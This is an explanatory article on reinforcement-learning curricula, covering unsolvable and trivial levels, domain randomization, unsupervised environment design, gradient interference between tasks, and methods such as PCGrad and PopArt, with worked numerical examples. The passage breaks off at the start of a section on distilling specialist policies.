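# Unsolvable and Uninformative Tasks in Reinforcement Learning, and Unsupervised Environment Design

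## What does it mean to train an agent on a distribution of environments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Researchers often train one agent on many versions of an environment, such as different mazes, race tracks, or terrains, to prepare it for versions it hasn't seen. The simplest way to supply those versions is to draw them at random, but some of the resulting tasks are impossible for any agent and others are ones this agent has already mastered, and it learns little from either. Unsupervised environment design (UED), a family of methods known by that name since 2020, chooses the training environments automatically, usually to suit the agent's current abilities. Researchers still disagree about whether this produces more robust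 agents than random drawing does.

### Returns, values and updates

One example is a small maze on a square grid. The agent stands in one cell, faces one of four directions, and can turn left, turn right or step forward. In the version that Jiang (2023) used in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, the agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch of cells in front of it. It earns a single reward of 1 − T/250 when it reaches the goal, where T is the number of steps it took. If it doesn't reach the goal within 250 steps, the attempt, or episode, ends with a reward of 0.

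The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor γ lies a little below 1 (0.995 in Jiang's mazes). The value function is the return that the agent can expect on average from a given situation if it keeps to its present policy:

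$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t \mid s_t = s]$$

In practice a neural network learns to estimate V while the policy is still changing, so the estimate may be wrong. The temporal-difference error measures how wrong it looks after a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts a value of 0.3 at a corner. The agent steps round it and gets no reward, but the goal is now in view and the prediction rises to 0.7. The error is 0 + 0.995 × 0.7 − 0.3, or about 0.4, so the step went better than predicted.

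The advantage of an action compares it with the policy's average behavior in the same situation. If Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a and then following the policy, the advantage is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Programs have to estimate this too. The usual recipe, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the present and later temporal-difference errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}$$

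The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. Low values rely on the network's predictions, which may be biased, and high values rely on the rewards received, which are noisy.

The advantage then drives the learning step. Let w stand for the weights of the policy network and J for the expected return. A policy-gradient update moves w in the direction

$$\nabla_w J \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

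Each update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Jiang, like most researchers in this field, used a variant called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which caps how much each update can gain by changing an action's probability.

### Levels and the level space

None of this requires more than one maze. To describe a whole collection of them, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process lists an environment's states, actions and observations, its rules for moving between states and handing out rewards, and a discount factor. The underspecified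 kind adds a set Θ of free parameters, and the probability of the next state depends on them:

$$\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$$

Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. In Unsupervised Environment Design (UED), a developer supplies an environment with open parameters, and the problem is to produce a distribution over their settings that helps a particular policy keep learning.

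In the original definition, the parameters may change at every time step. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot pushed by extra forces as it moves. Later papers mostly keep one setting θ fixed for a whole episode, but they differ on what θ may control. In *TRACED* (2025), the parameters determine the starting state and the transitions, while all settings share one reward function. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the reward vary. Either way, fixing every free parameter gives one complete environment, which researchers call a level, after video games. The level space is the set of all levels that the parameters allow.

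For the maze, the free parameters are the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. Jiang's grid is 15 × 15 with a solid border, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 usable cells. A level generator gets 50 turns to place a wall, then places the goal and the agent. There are more than 10^43 ways to choose 50 cells out of 169, even before placing the start and goal. Jiang trained maze agents for 250 million steps, which is a million episodes if each runs to its full length. An agent therefore trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible levels. *PACE* (2026) explains that levels are selected because training on every one is infeasible.

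### Domain randomization

Domain randomization (DR) draws the agent's levels from a fixed distribution, usually uniform, regardless of what the agent can already do. UED papers often call the agent in training the student and the process that proposes its levels the teacher. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) writes the teacher's aim as maximizing a utility U(π, θ) that depends on the student's policy π and the level θ. DR is the case in which U is constant, so no level is preferable to any other. Dennis and colleagues trace DR to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which someone with no grounds for thinking one outcome more likely than another should treat all outcomes as equally likely.

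Domain randomization (DR) appeals to developers who don't know exactly what environment their agent will face. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn in simulation to pick objects from a warehouse bin. The developer doesn't know how the real objects will lie, but can easily vary their positions in simulation. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* why more variation can help. The more kinds of simulated environment the agent trains on, the more likely it is that the real one will be similar to something in training.

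A wide range of environments can include many that are too hard for the agent, and a range that suits one robot can be far too hard for another. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, chose terrain ranges for one four-legged robot so that uniformly drawn levels were neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. They then used the same ranges, scaled for body size, on four other robots. The best of fourteen training methods solved about 43% of uniformly drawn levels for the original robot, 19% for the Unitree Go1, and no more than 5% for each of the other three.

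Sampling parameters uniformly also doesn't give an even spread of the things a designer cares about. Blocks scattered at random seldom line up into corridors, as Dennis and colleagues point out, so an agent can train on random layouts for a long time and rarely encounter anything a person would call a maze. Jiang adds that the distribution depends on quirks of the generator. Under the 50-turn rule, for instance, placing a wall on top of another has no effect. A generator that picked every cell at random would leave about 43 walls on average and almost never fewer than 35, so nearly empty mazes would be missing from training although the level space contains them.

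### Testing inside and outside the training distribution

Researchers usually test the agent on zero-shot transfer, where it attempts unseen levels without further training. How to interpret a good score depends on where those levels come from.

One way to test an agent is on new levels drawn from the training distribution. Kirk and colleagues describe the standard procedure for Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, in which the agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on levels drawn from the full range. This test detects memorization. It is weaker when the training levels already come from the whole level space, as they do with DR in the maze, because nearly every training level is then new too. In that setting, Kirk and colleagues regard held-out levels mainly as a check on how well the agent has learned its training task. They also warn against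 relying on the generalization gap, the training return minus the test return, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of zero.

The other option is to test on levels from outside the training distribution, and how far outside matters. Kirk and colleagues imagine an agent trained on varied friction under normal gravity, and on varied gravity under normal friction. Low friction with low gravity would be a new combination of familiar values, whereas friction lower than any in training would require extrapolation. They see no reason to expect a standard agent to extrapolate correctly. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) states that zero-shot generalization from a few training settings is impossible without additional structure or prior knowledge.

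Four kinds of environment supply much of the evidence on UED, and each has its own version of the outside test.

- Minigrid mazes are grid worlds like the one above. The test mazes include labyrinths drawn by hand and, in Jiang's experiments, generated mazes of up to 101 × 101 cells.
- In CarRacing the agent steers, accelerates and brakes around a closed track that it sees from above. Jiang trained on smooth curves through 12 random control points and tested on 20 Formula One circuits, which no such curve can reproduce.
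- BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot crossing two-dimensional ground. Eight parameters govern its stumps, stairs, pits and roughness, and the tests include courses built around a single type of obstacle.
- Simulated legged robots walk over three-dimensional terrain. In the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues a level consists of eight terrain parameters and a random seed, and the outside test uses seven structured families such as stairs, slopes and trenches.

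The phrase "outside the distribution" is often used loosely. The giant mazes and the Formula One circuits lie beyond the training level space, but Jiang's single-obstacle courses for BipedalWalker do not clearly do so, since their stump heights and pit widths, for example, fall within the ranges that DR samples. Dennis and colleagues more carefully class their Four Rooms maze as within the distribution but very unlikely to come up at random. An agent may fail on a layout like that more because it rarely practiced it than because it cannot extrapolate.

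### Four kinds of level

If we freeze an agent at one moment in training and let it attempt the same maze many times, the attempts differ because its policy is probabilistic. The fraction that reach the goal is the agent's success rate on that level, p.

Some mazes are unsolvable because they have no route from start to goal, so p is zero for every agent. A breadth-first search, which explores every cell reachable from the start, can check whether a maze is solvable without running an agent. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) used this check on generated mazes. It produced unsolvable ones by adding an obstacle at a junction on the route and confirming that it cut off the goal, so an unsolvable maze can be almost identical to a solvable one.

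Other mazes have a route to the goal, but the agent never finds it, perhaps because the goal lies beyond several dead ends and the agent has not yet learned to turn back. For now, p is again zero. The agent solves some mazes only sometimes, so p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Learnability, defined as p(1 − p), is highest for mazes the agent solves half the time. The agent has mastered the remaining mazes and solves them on practically every attempt. *Active Curriculum Refinement* sets a stricter standard for mastery: zero regret, where regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that always reaches the goal in 80 steps when 30 would do has a success rate of 1 but earns 0.2 less reward than it could.

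As the agent learns, mazes move among the beyond-reach, sometimes-solved and mastered groups. An untrained agent turns and steps more or less at random, so it occasionally reaches a goal two cells away but almost never a distant one. Once it can follow a corridor, it reaches nearby goals routinely and can reach some distant ones. When it learns to back out of dead ends, it can solve more of the hard mazes. Mazes can also move back to a harder group if the agent loses a skill. Mazes without a route to the goal never change groups, however long training lasts.

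The share of unsolvable levels depends on the generator. *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search* (2022) compared level generators and reported that only 0.2% of the mazes from a purely random one could be solved. *AutoDIME* (2022) designed a 20-room maze environment so that only a small fraction of random draws were solvable, to test whether a teacher would avoid the unsolvable ones. A generator that placed fewer walls would leave more routes open.

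The rules for success also affect which levels an agent can solve. The robot Spot has a low top speed for its size. Gilewicz and colleagues calculated that in six-second episodes, even if it walked perfectly on flat ground, it would cover the required distance on only about half the levels, so they lengthened its episodes to 15.6 seconds.

Outside the maze, there is often no equivalent of breadth-first search for checking whether a level can be solved. None of the fourteen methods in that robot benchmark produced a policy that could cross a trench on Spot or the Unitree Go2. The trenches may be impossible for those bodies, or training may have failed, and we can't tell which from the failures alone. Even a level the agent can already solve some of the time may produce no successes in a small sample. Gilewicz and colleagues run 32 copies of the robot on each training level. If the true success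 rate is one in twenty, all 32 independent attempts will fail about 19% of the time.

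## Why do impossible and trivial tasks slow or stop learning?

The advantage scales every policy-gradient update, so a level on which all advantages are zero leaves the policy as it was. To see which levels those are, suppose that an attempt earns 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and that every action in the attempt shares one advantage. Suppose also that the value estimate is exactly right, so it equals the success rate p. A success then has an advantage of 1 − p and a failure has one of −p. These average out to zero on every level, so the average square is a better guide to how much a level can teach:

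$$\mathbb{E}[A^2] = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how inconsistent the agent is on the level. The advantage is zero on an unsolvable level, where every attempt returns 0 against a baseline of 0, and on a mastered level, where every attempt returns 1 against a baseline of 1.

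The same quantity limits the size of the update. Write G for the sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over the actions in an attempt. The expected update from the level is E[AG], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[A\,G] \rVert^2 \le p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\lVert G \rVert^2$$

Two levels with the same success rate p can produce updates of different sizes because G differs between them. But p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a 50% success rate to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, and the limit on the update's size falls with it.

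The maze reward from the previous section also depends on speed, so an agent that always reaches the goal can still learn to take a shorter route, but the signal is weak. Suppose the agent takes 30 steps half the time and 40 steps otherwise. It earns 0.88 or 0.84, so its advantages are ±0.02 and their average square is 0.0004. On a success-or-failure level that the agent solves half the time, the average square is 0.25, which is 625 times larger.

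### A batch of random levels

Suppose a teacher draws 1,000 levels at random. Of these, 550 are unsolvable, the agent has mastered 350, and it solves the other 100 half the time. If p is the agent's chance of solving a level, the average of p(1 − p) is 100 × 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.025. If the agent solved each level half the time, the average would be 0.25, so random sampling yields a tenth as much signal per level.

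Unsolvable mazes make up a larger share of the batch if we count steps instead of levels, because a failed attempt runs until time is up. Suppose unsolvable mazes take the full 250 steps, mastered ones take 40, and half-solved ones average 175. The unsolvable mazes then make up 55% of the levels but 81% of the steps.

The optimizer can partly compensate for this. Rutherford and colleagues use Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a gradient ten times smaller doesn't make the steps ten times smaller. But the batch still contains information from only 100 levels, and scaling up the step also scales up the noise.

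### Getting the first reward

An untrained agent may get no learning signal at all, which is a worse problem than dilution. If it solves a level once in 1,000 attempts, it needs on average 1,000 attempts, or about 250,000 steps in the maze, to succeed once. If nearly every level is this hard, whole batches contain no reward. All the advantages are then zero, so the update contains no information about which actions were better.

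Learning usually starts because some levels are easy enough to solve by accident. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-dimensional physics simulator in which the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one. In one level, a car has to drive away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained from scratch on that level alone never reached the target in a billion steps. Another agent, trained for five billion steps on random levels, succeeded in about 5% of attempts without having seen the level before, and became reliable after a little more training. But the general agent overcame this kind of failure on only 2 of 74 hand-made levels, so training on random levels is not a reliable fix.

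### Dense rewards and wrong predictions

In many environments the agent also earns reward for progress, called a dense reward. JaxNav, the robot-navigation simulator that Rutherford and colleagues built, gives 4 points for reaching the goal and 0.25 for each metre closer, and subtracts 4 for a collision. On an unsolvable level the robot's returns still vary with how close it gets and whether it crashes, so the advantages are not zero and p(1 − p) no longer measures the signal. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns instead.

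Some of these updates may be useful. Matthews and colleagues tested a trained agent on scenes where the goal was out of reach at the top, and it tended to steer whatever body it had toward the spot below the goal. A distance-based reward can therefore give the agent a sensible target even when success is impossible. In four-robot JaxNav, the other robots can still learn from a level that is impossible for one of them.

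But the agent can also learn the wrong behavior from these updates. If we ignore discounting, the total reward for getting closer to the goal is proportional to the starting distance minus the final distance. The best policy in an unsolvable maze is therefore to stop at the reachable point nearest the goal, which may be a dead end on the wrong side of a wall. In a solvable maze, that habit would keep the agent from going around the wall. The car that needs a run-up has the same problem, because backing away from the goal reduces its reward.

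Even without dense rewards, unsolvable levels can produce updates if the value network is wrong. The derivation above assumed a correct baseline for each level, but the maze agent has a narrow view, so solvable and unsolvable mazes can look identical at the start. Suppose half of the mazes that look alike have no route and the agent always solves the others. The best available prediction is 0.5, so each failure has an advantage of −0.5 and each success has an advantage of +0.5, although the agent has nothing to learn from any of these mazes. The expected value of G is zero, so the updates cancel out over many attempts, but in a finite batch they don't cancel exactly and leave some noise.

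Generalized advantage estimation can add a bias. Suppose the goal that comes into view in the earlier corner example is sealed off behind a wall. The step round the corner still gets a temporal-difference error of about 0.4, and the correction comes only when the episode ends without a reward. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the settings in JaxNav, a correction 50 steps later has a weight of only about 5% in the original step's advantage. The update therefore reinforces walking toward unreachable goals until the value network learns to recognize them.

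The value network also trains on these levels, and where it shares layers with the policy network, its updates change the policy too. Many versions of PPO also include a small bonus for acting randomly. When all the advantages are zero, only this bonus still acts on the policy directly, and it pushes the agent away from what it has learned. It is less clear how much harm these effects do in practice. Rutherford and colleagues hypothesize that the value estimates in JaxNav are poor because the robot senses so little of its surroundings.

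### Why wider ranges add useless levels

Widening the range of every parameter to make an agent more robust can leave very few solvable levels, because a level is solvable only if all its parameters are manageable together. Suppose a terrain has eight parameters, and each is manageable over 80% of its range, independently of the others. The share of solvable levels is then 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If a developer doubles every range by extending it at the hard end, each parameter is manageable over only 40% of its range, and the solvable share drops to about 0.07%.

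Widening the range of tasks at the easy end adds trivial levels instead of impossible ones. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) widened the range in each direction to test curriculum methods. Its two-legged walker crosses a track with stumps, and two parameters set the stumps' height and spacing. Raising the maximum height made almost 80% of the tasks infeasible. Allowing negative heights made half of the task space trivial.

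In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) measured how constraints compound when the task varies as well as the level. Their levels have up to six rooms, joined by doors that may be locked, and contain colored balls, squares and keys. A task is a sequence of one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. A task–level pair is unsolvable if, for example, the task requires a ball and the level has none, or the only ball is behind a locked door and the agent can't get the key. The table gives the share of solvable pairs in six-room levels with the most objects.

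| Steps in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task drawn independently of the level | 30.9% | 10.6% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Task restricted to objects in the level | 85.8% | 80.9% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 75.1% |

In the first row, each extra step removes roughly two thirds of the pairs that were still solvable. If the steps were independent, only 0.3% of the five-step pairs would be solvable. The measured figure is twice that, probably because a level that has the object for one step is more likely to have the objects for the others. In the second row, the solvable share falls much more slowly, because the objects are always present and only locked doors can make them unreachable.

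Random placement also rarely creates the arrangements that require a new skill, such as corridors. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, add a key and a locked door to the usual maze. In most random layouts the agent can reach the goal without going through the door, so it can ignore the key. Very few layouts require the key, and these are potentially the hardest to learn. An agent may therefore master nearly every layout the generator produces without learning to unlock a door. Mead and colleagues find that layouts requiring the key become even harder to sample as the grid grows from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21.

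### How many random levels are useless?

The share of randomly generated tasks that are solvable depends heavily on the generator. In *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search*, the random baseline almost never made a solvable maze, but 8% of its levels for the platform game Mario were solvable. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks and levels independently over the whole range of rooms, objects and task lengths, and found that 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. The figure was 3.9% for tasks with more than one way to succeed.

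Other generators produce far fewer impossible levels. *Avalon* (2022), a benchmark of procedurally generated worlds, had people play 1,000 levels covering 20 tasks and concluded that only one level was truly impossible.

These figures leave out trivial levels. Matthews and colleagues write that most random levels in Kinetix are trivial or unsolvable, and that larger scenes seem more likely to be unsolvable, but they give no percentages. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) shows random Minigrid mazes from the end of training, including both trivial and unsolvable ones.

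Rutherford and colleagues come closest to measuring the signal itself. They repeatedly tested their agent on randomly sampled levels during training and averaged the results. The mean of p(1 − p) was 0.01, or 4% of the maximum, which is lower than in the worked example above. The mean success rate was 0.69 and the median 0.99. Nearly all the levels must therefore have had success rates close to 0 or 1, with roughly three in ten near 0. We can't tell from the success rates alone how many of those three in ten were unsolvable and how many were just too hard for the agent at the time.

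Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested whether the share of solvable levels affects what the agent learns. They trained an agent by domain randomization for about 4.2 billion steps. When 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, the agent solved almost none of 10,000 solvable test problems. Prioritized level replay, an adaptive method that stores and reuses promising levels, did far better with the same generator. The generator therefore produced enough solvable pairs for an agent to learn from, but under domain randomization they were too rare among the unsolvable ones for the agent to learn much.

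The researchers then restricted each task to objects in its level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Domain randomization now did as well as the adaptive methods, and all of them solved about 91.6% of a hand-designed test set. The adaptive methods gained only 1 to 3 points from the change. With branching tasks, prioritized replay did slightly worse than domain randomization.

The comparison is imperfect because the restriction also made long solvable tasks much more common, so the agent practiced different problems as well as more solvable ones. It is still good evidence that random sampling can work with a moderate share of unsolvable levels but fails when nearly all levels are unsolvable. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that random sampling succeeded in earlier work on agents that follow formal instructions because the environments made most tasks solvable.

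### Can solvability checks or narrower ranges fix this?

That experiment supports an objection to adaptive curricula. If unsolvable levels are the problem, the developer could instead improve the generator, or check each level and discard the impossible ones.

In some environments, making sure that a task can be solved takes little computation. A breadth-first search is enough for mazes. For Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, *CAST* (2026) fills each room by playing backward, which guarantees a solution. For Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle, it draws boards at random and keeps those for which an exact solver finds a solution of the desired length. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a more complex check, which finds the objects the agent can reach and then tries opening locked doors in different orders. The order matters because a later step may require a door that is still locked.

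Checking for some trivial levels can take even less computation. Matthews and colleagues simulate each physics level with all motors and thrusters switched off, and discard it if the goal is still met. They have no similar check for unsolvable levels, which they describe as largely intractable to identify. Similarly, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues say that a generator may have to solve a problem to guarantee that a solution exists.

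Mead and colleagues get around this by treating any level that the agent has never solved as unsolvable, which risks discarding levels the agent could learn later. Early failures can be misleading. In Avalon, 26 levels had no successful playthrough at first, but when more people tried them, they solved 20.

Even a perfect solvability check does not remove mastered levels. In the batch of 1,000, removing the 550 unsolvable levels leaves 350 mastered and 100 half-solved ones. The average signal rises from 0.025 to 0.056, which is still less than a quarter of the maximum, and it will fall again as the agent masters more levels. The check also keeps solvable levels that are currently far too hard for the agent.

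Checking that levels are solvable can greatly help a method that looks for hard levels. Rutherford and colleagues tried selecting the JaxNav levels on which the agent failed most often. This matched their best method when they sampled only solvable levels, but performed poorly when they sampled from all levels, because it favored the unsolvable ones.

The other simple fix is to narrow the ranges by hand, which can make learning possible when every method fails on a wide range. In a second environment, Romac and colleagues found that no curriculum method could teach a climbing robot to master more than 1% of its test tasks, yet they could train a good climber on a restricted part of the task space. But someone has to know which part to choose, and a range that suits one robot can be impossible for another, as the four-legged robots in the previous section showed.

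Narrow ranges also exclude many levels that are hard but solvable. Suppose each parameter adds some difficulty and a level is solvable if the total stays under a limit. With two parameters, the solvable levels form a triangle, and the largest rectangle that fits inside it covers half the area. With n parameters, the best set of ranges that excludes every unsolvable level keeps only n!/nⁿ of the solvable ones, which is 0.24% for eight parameters. Real terrain won't follow this rule exactly, and a developer could accept some unsolvable levels in exchange for more variety. But with a separate range for each parameter, a developer can't allow a wide pit on smooth ground, where it is fine, and exclude the same pit after a tall stump, where it is impossible.

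Researchers introduced two methods in 2019 for choosing the ranges automatically. Dennis and colleagues describe Mehta and colleagues' Active Domain Randomization as learning which parameter values reduce performance most compared with a reference environment. If so, it has no obvious way to tell a hard setting from an impossible one, since both reduce performance. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, developed for a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube, starts from a single easy setting and widens the ranges as the agent masters the levels at their edges.

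Romac and colleagues tested OpenAI's method on their stump tracks in 2021. Given a good starting point and a definition of mastery, it was among the top three of eight methods on three of five tests. When they started it in a randomly chosen region, it did no better than uniform sampling on any test. When they scattered the feasible tasks among infeasible ones, it did worse than uniform sampling, because its ranges stopped growing once they reached a region the agent couldn't solve.

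## How do updates from different tasks interfere with one another?

Even if every level in a batch has something to teach, the lessons may not add up. Each level produces its own gradient, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the return on that level fastest. The agent takes a single step along the sum of these gradients, and a step that helps on one level can hurt on another. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their inner product is negative:

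$$g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$$

For a small step, the change in a task's return is proportional to the inner product of the step and that task's gradient. Suppose a network has two weights, and two tasks have the gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. Their sum is (−1, 1), which has an inner product of −1 with g₁ and 3 with g₂. A small step along the sum therefore raises the return on task 2 and lowers it on task 1.

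Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2 = (0.2,\ 0.4) \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_2 \cdot g_1}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1 = (0,\ 1)$$

The new sum is (0.2, 1.4). Its inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 0.2 and 1, so both tasks improve. With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each gradient with all the others in random order and changes a gradient only when it conflicts with another.

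### When does conflict do harm?

An update that improves both tasks can raise the total return more slowly than one that makes a task worse. The two steps in the example have the same length, but the plain sum raises the total return by 2 for each unit of step size, and PCGrad raises it by only 1.2. If the aim is a high average return, it makes sense to lose a little on one task to gain more on another. Yu and colleagues accept this and write that conflict is not harmful by itself. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the return curves sharply, because a step then gains less on the dominant task, and loses more on the other, than the gradients predict.

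To see the effect of curvature, suppose that a step of size t in the direction (x, y) changes the total return by t(−x + y) − 15t²x². With t = 0.1, the plain sum gains 0.05 and PCGrad gains 0.114. With t = 0.01, the plain sum gains more, 0.0185 against 0.0119. PCGrad therefore does better than the plain sum here only if the steps are large enough for curvature to matter.

PCGrad can also stop too early. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (−3, 0), projection reduces both to zero, although a step to the left would raise the sum of the two objectives. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad ends either at the optimum or at a point where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They expect noise to make stopping at such a point unlikely in practice.

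### Levels without reward and shared value estimates

Unsolvable levels can leave the agent without a learning signal. If the only reward is at the goal and the value estimate is accurate, a maze that the agent never solves has a policy gradient of zero. PCGrad can't help because there is no conflict with other levels' gradients to remove, and it can't supply the missing signal.

Such a maze can still interfere with learning on the others through PPO's bonus for acting randomly and through the shared value network, as the previous section explained.

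Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, show that a shared value estimate can disrupt learning even when the same action is best in every environment. In their example, an agent chooses between the same two actions in an easy and a hard environment, each half the time. The first action is better in both, earning 1 rather than 0.9 in the easy environment and 0.2 rather than 0 in the hard one. As the agent comes to prefer it, a value network that doesn't receive the environment as an input learns to predict the average reward, 0.6. In the easy environment, the worse action then has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so the update makes it more likely. In the hard environment, the better action has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the update makes it less likely.

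These errors cancel on average, because subtracting the same baseline from every action leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The expected gradients of the two environments therefore don't conflict. But the agent learns from samples, and each sample changes the policy that generates the next one. Liu and colleagues prove that, in simple one-choice problems with exact values, the policy reaches the optimum whether the environments have separate values or share one. With separate values, every update after some point moves the policy closer to the optimum. With a shared value, if the best action earns more in some environments than in others, some updates keep moving the policy away from the optimum, though by shrinking amounts.

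Liu and colleagues then gave the value network, but not the policy, the identity of the current level. They trained a BipedalWalker agent on 100 terrains, 90 of them hard, and tested it on 100 unseen ones. Giving the value network a separate output for each terrain raised the average return from 90.7 to 190.4. On 16 Procgen games with 200 training levels each, the same change raised the normalized return on unseen levels by 40.8%. The method needs levels that recur, but under domain randomization nearly every maze is new. They suggest that the value network could instead receive the simulator's parameters.

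### Ray interference

Conflict does more damage when the agent's skill determines what data it collects. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, work this out for an agent that faces two situations and has two actions, with a different action correct in each. Let J₁ and J₂ be its chances of choosing correctly. The policy has one weight for each situation and a third that they share, which favors the first action in both. Raising the shared weight helps in the first situation and hurts in the second:

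$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,\,0,\,1) \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,\,1,\,-1)$$

The factors in front have the same p(1 − p) form as the learning signal in the previous section. If we write a for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂), the agent's skills change at the rates

$$\dot J_1 = 2a^2 - ab \qquad \dot J_2 = 2b^2 - ab$$

If the agent chooses correctly 50% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second, its rates of improvement are 0.1025 and −0.0063, so it gets worse in the second even though it practices both equally often. Once it has mastered the first, the gradient from that situation fades and the second can recover, but by then the agent rarely gets the second right and collects few examples of success. When its success rates are 99% and 1%, the total improves about 640 times more slowly than when both are 50%, which appears as a long plateau on the learning curve.

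Ray interference requires both conflicting gradients and a link between the agent's skill and the data it collects. If a supervisor supplies the correct action, the gradients conflict just as much, but the factor J(1 − J) becomes 1 − J. The signal is then strongest in the situation the agent handles worst, and the plateaus disappear. Giving each situation its own network removes the conflict, and the plateaus disappear then too. When Schaul and colleagues trained an agent on eight conflicting situations, it typically learned a few and then the rest one at a time, with exponentially longer plateaus.

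If the same thing happens with mazes, an agent may fail on a solvable maze because updates from easier mazes keep undoing its progress. A curriculum could help indirectly by giving neglected levels more practice, though Schaul and colleagues warn that favoring tasks with recent progress worsens the imbalance. Their evidence comes from these small problems, and they note that some large agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus, possibly because learning one task helps with the others more than it interferes.

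### Tasks with larger rewards

The policy gradient is proportional to the advantage, so multiplying a task's rewards by 100 makes its gradient 100 times larger. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* when they trained one agent on 57 Atari games. The running average of returns passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. Clipping every reward to a fixed range doesn't fully solve the problem, because some games give rewards far more often than others.

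Their method, PopArt, keeps a running mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the returns for each game i. It replaces the usual advantage with

$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s)$$

where G is the return and nᵢ(s) is the value network's prediction on the normalized scale. Whenever μᵢ or σᵢ changes, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the game's original units stay the same.

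Hessel and colleagues scored each game so that random play earned 0% and a human player 100%. PopArt raised the agent's median score from 0.3% to 107% with the original rewards, and from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards. An agent with separate value outputs for each game, but no normalization, did slightly worse than the original agent.

That last result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who got their gains from separate outputs alone. The results probably differ because returns vary by orders of magnitude between Atari games but much less between levels of one Procgen game. When Liu and colleagues added PopArt to their separate outputs, the gain on training levels fell from 24.2% to 10%.

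Normalizing each maze separately could even backfire. In the earlier example of a mastered maze, the advantages were only ±0.02. Dividing them by the standard deviation of the returns would make them ±1, so a small difference in speed would count as much as success or failure on a half-solved maze. On a maze the agent never solves, every return is zero, so there are no differences to scale up.

### Training specialists and combining them

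Another way to limit interference is to train separate policies on different parts of the parameter range, then train a single policy to imitate them (distillation). *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* (2017) clusters the starting states, trains a local policy on each cluster, and repeatedly merges the local policies into a central one.

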